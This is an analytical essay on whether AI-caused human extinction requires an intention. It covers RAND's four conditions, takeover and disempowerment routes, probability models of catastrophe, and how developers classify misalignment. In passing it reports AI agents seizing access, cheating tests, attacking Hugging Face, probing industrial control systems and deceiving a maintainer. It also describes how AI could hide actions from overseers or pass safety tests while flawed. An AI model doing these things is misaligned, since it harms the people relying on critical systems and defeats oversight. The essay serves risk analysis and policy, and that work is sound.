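The argument is weaker for the heating gases, which would keep warming the planet without further action. The researchers argue that nobody could release enough of them unintentionally, because the operation would have to be hidden from observers. But hiding something shows only that you don't want to be stopped. A factory owner who conceals emissions to avoid a fine isn't trying to make the Earth uninhabitable, and an AI system ordered to make a chemical as cheaply as possible might conceal its emissions for the same reason. Such a system is very unlikely to release a few hundred megatons before anyone intervenes, but if it did, it could kill everyone without trying to. Under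 the Model Penal Code, a person who did the same could be acting knowingly but not purposely.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon also describe how humanity could go extinct without such an actor. They warn that a collapse would leave the survivors much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people remained to rebuild. For example, an accident involving AI might kill most of humanity, and a volcanic eruption a century later might kill the rest. Their conclusion about intention is therefore more convincing for extinction that follows directly from an attack than for extinction in two stages.

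An AI system that did seek extinction would face further obstacles. According to Scientific American, the team found that it would need all four of the following:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
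- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

A list like this can make extinction look less likely than it is. If each of the four conditions had a one-in-ten chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be one in 10,000. But a system good at persuading people could talk them into giving it control of physical systems. If meeting one condition raised the chance of meeting each of the others to one in two, the overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.5^3, or one in 80. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the result depends as much on how the conditions are connected as on how demanding each one is.

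### Who would have to want it

The claim that extinction requires an actor who seeks it is easily confused with the claim that people would have to give an AI that objective. The Sociable replaces the first claim with the second when it says the report found that AI could cause considerable devastation "if it were programmed to do so". The claims differ because an AI system can pursue an outcome nobody programmed it to pursue, as the agent that hoarded keys did.

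Vermeer makes only the claim about an actor. He writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but also that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four requirements, including the objective, "perhaps even unintentionally". The two statements are compatible because people might build the system by mistake, and the system might then pursue extinction systematically.

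| How the objective arises | Example | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wants extinction** | A doomsday cult directs an AI system to bring it about. | Engineered |
| **A person sets the objective without wanting the outcome** | Someone repeats the ChaosGPT stunt with a far more capable agent. | Engineered |
| **The system adopts it as a means** | A system works out that people will switch it off unless it kills them all. | Emergent |
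| **Training produces it as an end** | Developers try to train a helpful system and get one that values a world without people. | Emergent |

Every row includes an actor that seeks extinction. To show that only the engineered cases matter, one would also have to show that an AI never acquires this objective unless people build it in. LeCun and Searle argued something close to this. The RAND study does not support them, because it deliberately left out the question of whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

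Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two broad paths: people weaponizing extremely powerful AI and people losing control of it. An intention to cause extinction could arise on either path.

Several of Vermeer's recommendations would make extinction harder to bring about, whether the intention came from a cult or a misaligned AI system. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. He also argues that AI safety research is worth investing in even for people who doubt the extinction risk, because it also reduces smaller and more certain harms.

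He opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which appeared the same month, takes nearly the opposite position. It describes the likelihood of extinction on the present course as unacceptably high, and urges the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. Showing that extinction needs an intention wouldn't settle this disagreement, because a machine could have that intention even if nobody meant to make it hostile.

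### Taking control first

In RAND's scenarios, an AI has to prepare its attack while people still run the world and can stop it. Critics of the report think a hostile system would more plausibly take control of society first and choose its means afterwards. Conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of almost nine million, surrendered within a day.

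Once an AI had control, several obstacles RAND identified would shrink. It wouldn't have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors who worked for it, and it could spend centuries on a plan that would otherwise have to succeed before anyone noticed.

The Dutch example also supports RAND's argument. The occupiers still needed Dutch workers to run the country, and they lost control of it after five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI would need control almost everywhere, and until machines could do the necessary work, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive. Taking control first would make the killing easier, but it would require conquering the world, and nobody has shown whether that would be harder than killing everyone without taking control.

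The objection is more damaging to the claim about intention. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing the land those animals lived on. An AI that controlled the world's farmland might likewise put it to some other use, and people with no power to stop it could starve. Survivors could die out without the system hunting them down or even having a policy about them, if it controlled what they needed to live and gave no weight to their survival.

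Such an outcome could take a long time. A respondent in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who contributed to research on gradual disempowerment, thinks extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or more slowly, as people lose their power. RAND's researchers could fairly answer that their conclusion covers only the scenarios they examined, but then the report cannot be used to dismiss the slower route.

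### Dangers outside the three technologies

Some causes of extinction, such as an asteroid impact, need no intention. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh also lists a catastrophic physics accident among the threats that people might create. He finds that every proposed cause would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. This supports RAND's view that extinction is hard to bring about, but not the view that it would need an intention.

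Geist's remark about a larger arsenal suggests another exception. A government could build weapons capable of killing everyone purely as a deterrent and connect them to an automatic launch system like the Soviet dead hand. A false alarm could then cause extinction even though neither the government nor the machine had sought it. The danger would probably still count as engineered, because the government would have been reckless.

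The RAND team couldn't study technologies that haven't been invented, so its three cases were a reasonable place to start. Critics often reply that a beginner can't predict which moves a chess grandmaster will make but can still predict who will win. The comparison assumes that a superior AI could find a winning move. The beginner's prediction is based on countless past games, but no one has seen an AI overcome the physical obstacles to killing a whole species. Intelligence may not be enough if every available method takes years of visible industrial work. Still, three cases are too few to show that every method has the same obstacles, particularly when the people choosing the cases are less capable than the AI they are trying to imagine.

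### Collapse and disempowerment

RAND made its question precise by considering only extinction, but this left out other permanent disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines two of these alongside extinction. Its central thesis is that none of the three requires a conscious or hostile machine, or an explicit intention to harm humanity.

| Outcome | What it means | How it might happen without anyone seeking it |
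|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | No living humans remain. | An AI in control of the world's farmland puts it to another use. |
| **Irreversible collapse** | People may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. | Failures spread through power, food and communications, and the survivors never recover. |
| **Permanent disempowerment** | People may be healthy and prosperous, but they permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it. | Governments and companies hand over decisions one at a time until nobody can take them back. |

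The table's examples are illustrations, and Sienicki and Sienicki would ask for much more before accepting any of them. They insist that evidence of severe harm isn't evidence of extinction, and that each step from a local failure to a permanent outcome needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people couldn't intervene, adapt or survive somewhere. RAND's researchers ask for much the same explanation and think it would have to include an intention. Sienicki and Sienicki don't give a detailed alternative, so they don't refute RAND's conclusion about extinction.

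Disempowerment is the clearest case of a permanent loss that needs no harmful objective. Suppose a water utility lets an AI system set its prices, a ministry lets one draft its regulations, and a court lets one sort its cases. Each choice to delegate might be sensible, because the systems do the work better than people did. After enough such choices, officials might keep their titles but lack the knowledge or staff to overrule the systems. This would be permanent disempowerment only if people also had no realistic way to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki regard dependence alone as insufficient, because people delegate decisions all the time and take many of them back.

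They also show how this route fits into an estimate of the total risk. In simplified notation,

*P* = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*.

*P* is the probability that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs. *p* is the probability that AI contributes to a civilization-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if that happens, and *g* is the probability of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. If *p* is 5 per cent, *Q* is 98 per cent and *g* is 1 per cent, then *P* is 1.1 per cent, and the catastrophe contributes only 0.1 percentage points of that. Nobody knows the real values, but with these values a study of only sudden disasters would miss about ten elevenths of the risk.

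Not everyone at RAND limits existential risk to extinction. The Debrief quotes Benjamin Boudreaux as saying that AI could also pose an existential risk if people stopped engaging in meaningful activity and lost their connection to one another. Whether that is as bad as extinction depends partly on values. Most people would probably rather live under machines they couldn't overrule than die, and survivors might find an unforeseen way to regain control, which would be impossible after extinction.

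Boudreaux also helped design an exercise about a disaster with no known motive. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US national security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, undermining economies, armed forces and society.

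The researchers wrote this scenario, so it isn't evidence that AI agents could do such damage, but it shows why intention would matter to a government during the crisis. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was the cause, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. Deterrence depends on someone fearing the consequences, and a president would have little to threaten an agent with if its motive were unknown. Backup power and secure communications would help whatever the cause, and participants wanted both in place beforehand.

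### The four conditions since May 2025

Events since RAND published its report have affected some of the four conditions more than others. It was already easy for a person to give an AI the objective of extinction, as someone did with ChaosGPT two years before the report. Later incidents show AI agents causing harm in pursuit of aims nobody intended them to have, but the step from a harmful aim to the aim of extinction is still hypothetical. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and Betley's retrained model only talked about enslaving humans.

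There is more evidence that agents can get into computers than that they can control machinery. Claude tried to reach the water utility's industrial systems during the Mexican campaign and failed. Robots could change this by letting a successful intrusion have direct physical effects. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker, possibly a rogue AI, might be only "one software update or hack away" from using capable robots for harm.

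Their warning is about future robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Most of the millions of robots in use when they wrote were much more specialized. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can't operate a chemical plant. But an AI might not need robots if it could hire people or trick them into doing the work.

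The evidence on deception is mixed. The agent that invented supporters in the UK institute's tests failed to fool the software's maintainer, while OpenAI's agents went unnoticed until a week after their attack had faded. But hiding from one distracted company for a week is far easier than hiding the production of hundreds of megatons of gas from the whole world.

The need for human maintainers has changed least. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's data centres, and the people who keep such centres supplied with power, cooling and spare parts would be among the victims of any extinction plan. Vermeer and colleagues think a generally capable robot could plausibly arrive in the near future, but acknowledge that many problems remain in making the underlying AI models practical. Replacing human maintainers would also take many machines, which would have to run power stations, mines and factories,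 and repair one another, without human help.

Vermeer's reason for this condition is that the AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse. That is convincing for a pandemic with isolated survivors, but less so for the heating gases. If a system had already released enough of them, the planet would keep warming even if the system stopped working the next day. A system that sought extinction might not try to preserve itself, so its dependence on people would protect them only until it had done enough damage.

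In the meantime, robot makers could make their machines less useful to an attacker by giving each one only the hardware its job requires, as Vermeer and colleagues recommend. A robot without the computing power to run an advanced model would need instructions from elsewhere, and people could cut that connection. Vermeer and colleagues concede that this would make general-purpose robots less economically valuable, and that a ban on the riskiest combinations would be hard to enforce against people who deliberately built robots that violated it.

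## Estimating the probability of each kind of danger

A list of what an AI system would need in order to cause a catastrophe doesn't show how likely the system is to have it. For one route to catastrophe over a fixed period, the probability is the product of four terms:

P(catastrophe) = P(aim) × P(access given aim) × P(capability given both) × P(not stopped given all three).

Suppose the route is an AI agent blacking out a whole region for a month, and the period is the coming year. P(aim) is the probability that an agent acquires an aim that would lead to such a blackout, whether a saboteur gives it that aim or the aim arises in training. The access term is the probability that an agent with that aim can reach the grid's controls. The capability term is the probability that an agent with the aim and the access has the skill to cause the blackout. The last term is the probability that people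 and safeguards then fail to prevent it.

This is a general rule of probability, so any dispute is about the numbers used in it. Each number has to be the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates of real risks.

### Why the conditions matter

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent has a harmful aim and a 1 per cent chance that it can reach the power grid's controls. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 per cent. But a saboteur in the control room could supply both the aim and the access. If every agent with a harmful aim gets access this way, the chance of both is 1 per cent, a hundred times as high.

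A harmful aim can also make access less likely. An operator who screens agents for harmful aims before connecting them might cut the chance of access to 0.1 per cent for agents that have such an aim. The chance that an agent has both a harmful aim and access would then be only 0.001 per cent.

The last term is especially easy to get wrong. A grid operator's safeguards may have stopped 99 of the last 100 incidents, but nearly all of those incidents were probably clumsy mistakes. If the safeguards would stop only half the agents capable of blacking out a region, an operator who uses that record to set P(not stopped) at 1 per cent has underestimated the risk fifty-fold.

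Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same set of factors to estimate every kind of AI risk, because different factors matter for different routes to harm. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. An analyst therefore needs a separate estimate for each route. Adding these estimates gives only an upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the sum counts a year twice if two routes both lead to catastrophe in that year.

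### How many people might try

The total probability of engineered danger depends heavily on how many people or groups might attempt an attack. If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent. It rises to about 63 per cent with 10,000 actors, or with 1,000 actors who keep trying for ten years.

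Cheaper and better AI could increase both the number of actors and each one's chance of success. If the number rose from 1,000 to 10,000 and each actor's chance doubled, the yearly probability of at least one success would rise from 9.5 to 86 per cent.

Extra actors matter less if they all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attack is impossible for everyone, because the grid lacks the weakness it would need. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per actor, but the probability that at least one of 10,000 actors succeeds is about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Adding more actors can't raise it above 10 per cent.

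### Attackers who adapt

In the 2000s, US officials decided which infrastructure to protect from terrorists using several methods based on a formula like risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

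Multiplying a site's average chance of attack by its average vulnerability understates the risk if attacks are more likely when the site is vulnerable. Suppose a reservoir has, on average, a 10 per cent chance of attack each year and is 50 per cent vulnerable. The formula gives a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack. But suppose the reservoir is completely vulnerable in half of all years and invulnerable in the others, and attackers can tell which. They have a 20 per cent chance of attacking in a vulnerable year and never attack otherwise. The averages are the same, but the actual chance of a successful attack is 10 per cent a year. The formula would rank this reservoir below another with a steady 7 per cent risk, although it is more dangerous.

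Using the chance of success given an attack would fix that error. Cox objects more fundamentally to assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how the opponent pursues its goals. In a simple example, a terrorist group will attack one of two water plants. Past behaviour suggests an 80 per cent chance that it will choose the eastern plant and a 20 per cent chance that it will choose the western one. An attack on an unprotected plant has a 50 per cent chance of success. The government can spend its whole budget on one plant, which cuts the chance of success there to 10 per cent, or split the money, which cuts it to 30 per cent at both. The table gives the probability of a successful attack.

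| Defence | If the group keeps to its past pattern | If the group attacks the weaker plant |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 50% |
| **Everything on the eastern plant** | 18% | 50% |
| **Split between the plants** | 30% | 30% |

An analyst who treats the 80 and 20 per cent as fixed will recommend protecting the eastern plant. If the group is watching, spending the money there achieves nothing. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. In this example, the defender would split the money. Real attackers seldom see every defence and may have their own reasons for preferring a target, so the true risk will often lie between the two columns.

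A US government assessment of bioterrorism faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an event tree, a branching diagram that follows a hypothetical attack from the decision to attack through to the consequences. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' choices as they would those of an earthquake or a reactor failure.

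The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), an independent review that the department requested, criticized how the department's assessment modelled terrorists. It also found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the review committee, write that this detail gave an illusion of precision. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

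Parnell and colleagues compare the method to a hypothetical forecast of the September 2001 attacks. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. But al-Qaeda looked for the attack that best served its purpose rather than choosing at random.

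The comparison is a good one, but the mistake is spreading probability over attacks a group would never choose, not multiplying small probabilities. A group that is certain to attack might have 100 possible targets and ten possible methods. If analysts treat all 1,000 combinations as equally likely, each gets a probability of 0.1 per cent, and they still add up to a certain attack. But suppose the group intends to carry out the worst combination, which would kill 3,000 people, and knows how. If the average combination would kill 30, the analysts will expect only 30 deaths.

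The review suggested three kinds of model that calculate which actions would best serve the terrorists' objectives, instead of requiring analysts to guess the probability of each action. The first treats both sides' choices as decisions and uses probabilities only for things neither side controls. In the second, the government invests in defences, the terrorists see them and respond, and the government then reacts with the resources those investments provided. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, and varies the consequences at random to reflect uncertainty about them.

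These models need assumptions about what the attackers want and know, which may be as uncertain as the probabilities they replace. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt the recommendations that were credible, substantiated and actionable. The National Academies' later *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. A function can allow each part to depend on the others, which multiplying fixed scores does not.

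Like human attackers, AI agents pose this problem because they can look for ways round a defence, as OpenAI's did. Fixed failure rates work better for errors that don't adapt to defences, such as an agent misreading a pressure sensor.

### Flaws that many systems share

The probability of emergent danger is hard to estimate partly because many organizations run their agents on the same few models, so their failures may have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 water utilities each use an agent that has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing dangerously this year. On average, one agent will fail whether or not the failures have a common cause, but a widespread disaster is more likely if they do.

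| Cause of failure | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent faults at each utility** | 1 | 63% | About 1 in 9 million |
| **Half the risk independent, half from a shared flaw** | 1 | 39% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| **One shared flaw that makes every agent fail together** | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Which case is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. Neighbouring utilities can send engineers and bottled water to one town, but nobody could do that for a thousand towns at once. The shared flaw is therefore probably the greater danger for water supplies, even though most years would pass without any failure. If a single failure could start a nuclear war, independent faults would be much worse, because the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

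A shared flaw doesn't always cause simultaneous failures. If an agent under-treats the water only when the reservoir is nearly empty, water treatment will fail in one town at a time, and the other towns will have warning after the first failure. A faulty software update that reaches every utility on the same night would give no such warning. Agents can also spread a problem by communicating, as OpenAI's did through their message board, and runs that started separately then no longer fail independently.

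The 0.1 per cent in the table is the chance that ordinary events trigger the shared flaw. Someone who discovered the flaw could also trigger it deliberately, perhaps at all 1,000 utilities. That attack would be an engineered danger, even though the flaw emerged without anyone intending it.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify these dangers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

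To take part, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They considered the 24 categories of risk in the MIT repository but estimated severity only where they claimed relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each category.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this first assuming no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy.

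Three of the categories bear most directly on engineered and emergent danger. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030.

| Category | Closest kind of danger | No additional measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | Engineered, because people use AI to attack | 21% | 12% |
| **AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values** | Mostly emergent | About 17% | 9% |
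| **AI possessing dangerous capabilities** | Either | 21.5% | 12% |

The experts gave engineered danger a slightly higher probability than emergent danger, but the difference is too small to mean much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, and the groups that rated the two categories only partly overlapped. Pragmatic measures cut both estimates by a little under half. That doesn't show that the two dangers are equally easy to reduce, since Saeri and colleagues left the measures vague and the experts may have imagined different ones.

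The percentages can't be added together either, because an AI system that helps someone make a weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 categories that each received at least 10 per cent. The experts weren't asked how far these risks depend on one another. If all 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18), but it could be as low as 10 per cent if they all depended on the same event.

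The 21 per cent chance of catastrophe covers a much broader range of events than the disasters that RAND considered. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it cost 100 billion dollars. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The gap reflects differences in both definitions and forecasters, so it doesn't show which group has better judgement.

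The Delphi estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do. They also note that in earlier research, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Even with pragmatic measures, the panel gave each of the 24 categories, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The format may explain part of this, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the top box simply to show that they aren't certain.

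However, the experts finished their estimates in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some might now give a higher figure for AI systems pursuing their own goals.

The average also obscures sharp disagreement among the experts about catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. One expert wrote that harm would come from human values imprinted in the model, not from any goals of its own. Another expected that by 2030 AI systems could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours, long enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. A third thought that many narrow systems, each managing something like a power grid, would cause many smaller harms.

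An average estimate of 17 per cent could come from a panel in which four fifths of the members say 1 per cent and the other fifth say 81 per cent. Nobody on that panel would believe the average, and evidence that settled the disagreement would move it a long way up or down. A government that didn't know which side was right could still sensibly plan for a 17 per cent risk.

### Models that put numbers on the steps

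Modellers can ask experts about each step that leads to a harm and combine the answers, instead of asking for one overall probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists several advantages of this approach. One is that a risk model can show which step AI makes easier, and therefore where a defence would help most. The paper also acknowledges that the numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

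*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a six-step method. The modeller splits a risk into scenarios and estimates how often someone or something starts each one, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm would follow. Suppose criminals make 50 attempts a year on a country's power companies, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs 40 million dollars. The expected loss is 40 million dollars a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss triples to 120 million dollars a year.

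Researchers have made the most progress on cyberattacks, for which they have a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models that estimate AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their success at each step and the damage. The modellers start from historical data, then ask experts how a given score on a test of hacking skill should change each number. They run the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which produces a range of losses. In these models, AI increases the risk from every type of attack covered, in some scenarios by making new attacks possible and in others by letting attackers work faster or bringing in less skilled people.

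Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. If an attack has six steps and the system has a 50 per cent chance at each, its chance of completing all six is 1.6 per cent if the steps are independent. If all six depend on the same skill, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Estimating the correlations is laborious because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

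A Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each uncertain quantity to the quantities it depends on, can represent some of these connections. A modeller can use one to make success at a later step depend on success at an earlier one. But the standard version can't include loops, such as a defender responding to an attacker who then responds to the defender. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models describe a single likely attack against a fixed defence, the weakness that Cox and the National Research Council criticized in 2008. Modellers could add the responses, but they would need still more numbers that nobody knows well. They could also update a simple model often, if they had the staff.

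A model that includes only some of the possible scenarios will also tend to underestimate the total risk. It may still help a utility choose between two defences, because models that give different estimates of the loss can give the same answer about which defence reduces it more. It is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe, because that requires an upper limit on the risk.

Emergent danger is harder to model than cyberattacks by people. Jackson and colleagues observe that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical parallels, and that researchers have no catalogue of the steps involved like the one they have for human attackers. Modellers therefore can't check their models against past catastrophes. They can test whether a small change in one input greatly changes the result, and they can compare models built on different assumptions, although those models may agree only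 because they share a mistake.

Because experts are scarce and expensive, some modellers also ask language models to play the part of experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the same kind of system both poses the risk and estimates it. The problem is worse for emergent danger than for engineered danger, because a system with a hidden harmful aim might have a reason to give a low estimate.

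### Which evidence should change the estimates

Different evidence bears on each term, and some of it is relevant to only one kind of danger.

| Term | Evidence about engineered danger | Evidence about emergent danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Threats, recruitment and failed attempts by people who want mass harm | How often agents pursue harmful aims in realistic work that nobody designed to provoke them |
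| **Access** | How quickly attackers get past a model's restrictions, and how many insiders could connect it to a critical system | How many critical systems have agents connected to them, and with what permissions |
| **Capability** | Tests in which researchers order an agent to attack | The same tests |
| **Not stopped** | Exercises in which the attackers can change their plans | How long real incidents went unnoticed, and how many sites depend on one model |

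The Hugging Face attack should raise estimates of how often AI agents seize access in pursuit of goals nobody gave them, but it provides almost no evidence about how many terrorists want to black out a city. The arrest of a group planning such a blackout should raise estimates of deliberate danger and leave estimates of emergent danger almost unchanged. If a new model breaks into a well-defended network in a test, both estimates should rise, because a saboteur and a misaligned agent could use the same skill.

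Evidence about AI's contribution to human attacks may become harder to obtain. Incident records rarely include whether the attackers used AI. Once nearly all attackers use AI, nobody will be able to observe how often attackers succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have AI assistance with those who don't.

How much a test result should change an estimate depends on how likely that result would be if the danger were real. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a grid agent has a dangerous flaw, and a test would reveal it 90 per cent of the time. An agent without the flaw always passes. If the agent passes, the chance that it has the flaw falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if a flawed agent could recognize the test and pass it 95 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the chance only to about 0.95 per cent.

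A good safety record can be equally uninformative. Suppose 1,000 utilities use agents built on the same model and go a year without a dangerous failure. If each agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing that year, the chance of no failures would be about 1 in 23,000, so the record is strong evidence that the independent risk is lower. But if the 1 per cent came from one flaw that would make all the agents fail together, the chance of no failures would be 99 per cent, so the record is little evidence against such a flaw. The utilities would have to look for it directly, for instance by testing the shared model with simulated droughts, faulty sensors and bad updates.

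## How companies and laws treat the two dangers

A utility that buys its agent from a large developer can't run all these tests itself, so it relies partly on what the developer publishes and what the law requires. Companies and legislators divide the dangers in different ways, so the same under-treated water could count as a mistake in one document and a malfunction in another, and fall outside the scope of a third.

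### Where the documents draw the line

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety sorts risks into four groups. Misuse is harm that a user tells the system to cause, against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is harm that the system causes knowingly and the developer didn't intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realizing it, as when an AI agent managing a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people and systems, where no single one is at fault. Emergent danger therefore falls into the last three groups.

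The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so an incident can be classed as a malfunction without establishing what the system knew. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts with what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It separates the causes of harm only afterwards, with one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model.

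Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models improve. At first, it came into force mainly to deal with human misuse, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered misalignment as practice for future requirements. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly left out threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. The company's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a long section on misalignment.

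The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. The table applies three of these schemes to the water utility.

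| Case | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report | Anthropic's misalignment section |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager orders the agent to make the water unsafe. | Misuse | Malicious use | Outside its scope |
| The agent under-treats the water, unaware that people will fall ill. | Mistake | Malfunction | Outside its scope |
| The agent under-treats the water, aware that people will fall ill. | Misalignment | Malfunction | Misalignment |

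Telling the last two cases apart would require seeing what the agent took into account. Anthropic acknowledges in its definition that the tools for this may not exist yet.

Anthropic also distinguishes "naturally emerging" misalignment from "engineered" misalignment, which thezvi paraphrases as misalignment somebody causes on purpose, for instance by planting data that corrupts the model's training. This category is much narrower than engineered danger. It includes a saboteur secretly training a model to disable pumps, but not a manager giving a harmful order to a sound model, because the order doesn't make the model misaligned. Anthropic argues that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, and devotes at most a page to that claim, compared with nearly 40 pages for the other seven claims.

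According to thezvi, Anthropic considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, escaping from the company's computers and undermining the decisions of major governments. None is a failure in a power grid or a water supply, so a utility learns very little about the risk to its pumps from reading "low risk" in the report.

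### Two verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, shows how differently a company can assess the same model for weapons and for misalignment.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Could the model help someone make a weapon? | Could the model's own misaligned behaviour cause a catastrophe? |
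| **Main evidence** | Tests of capability, compared with results for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Tests of behaviour, and the argument in the August Risk Report |
| **Conclusion** | Anthropic treats it as capable of helping with existing kinds of weapon (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). | The risk of catastrophic harm is low. |

The two conclusions are on different scales, so a reader can't tell from the card which danger is greater. CB-1 describes what the model can do without safeguards, whereas "low" is an estimate of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

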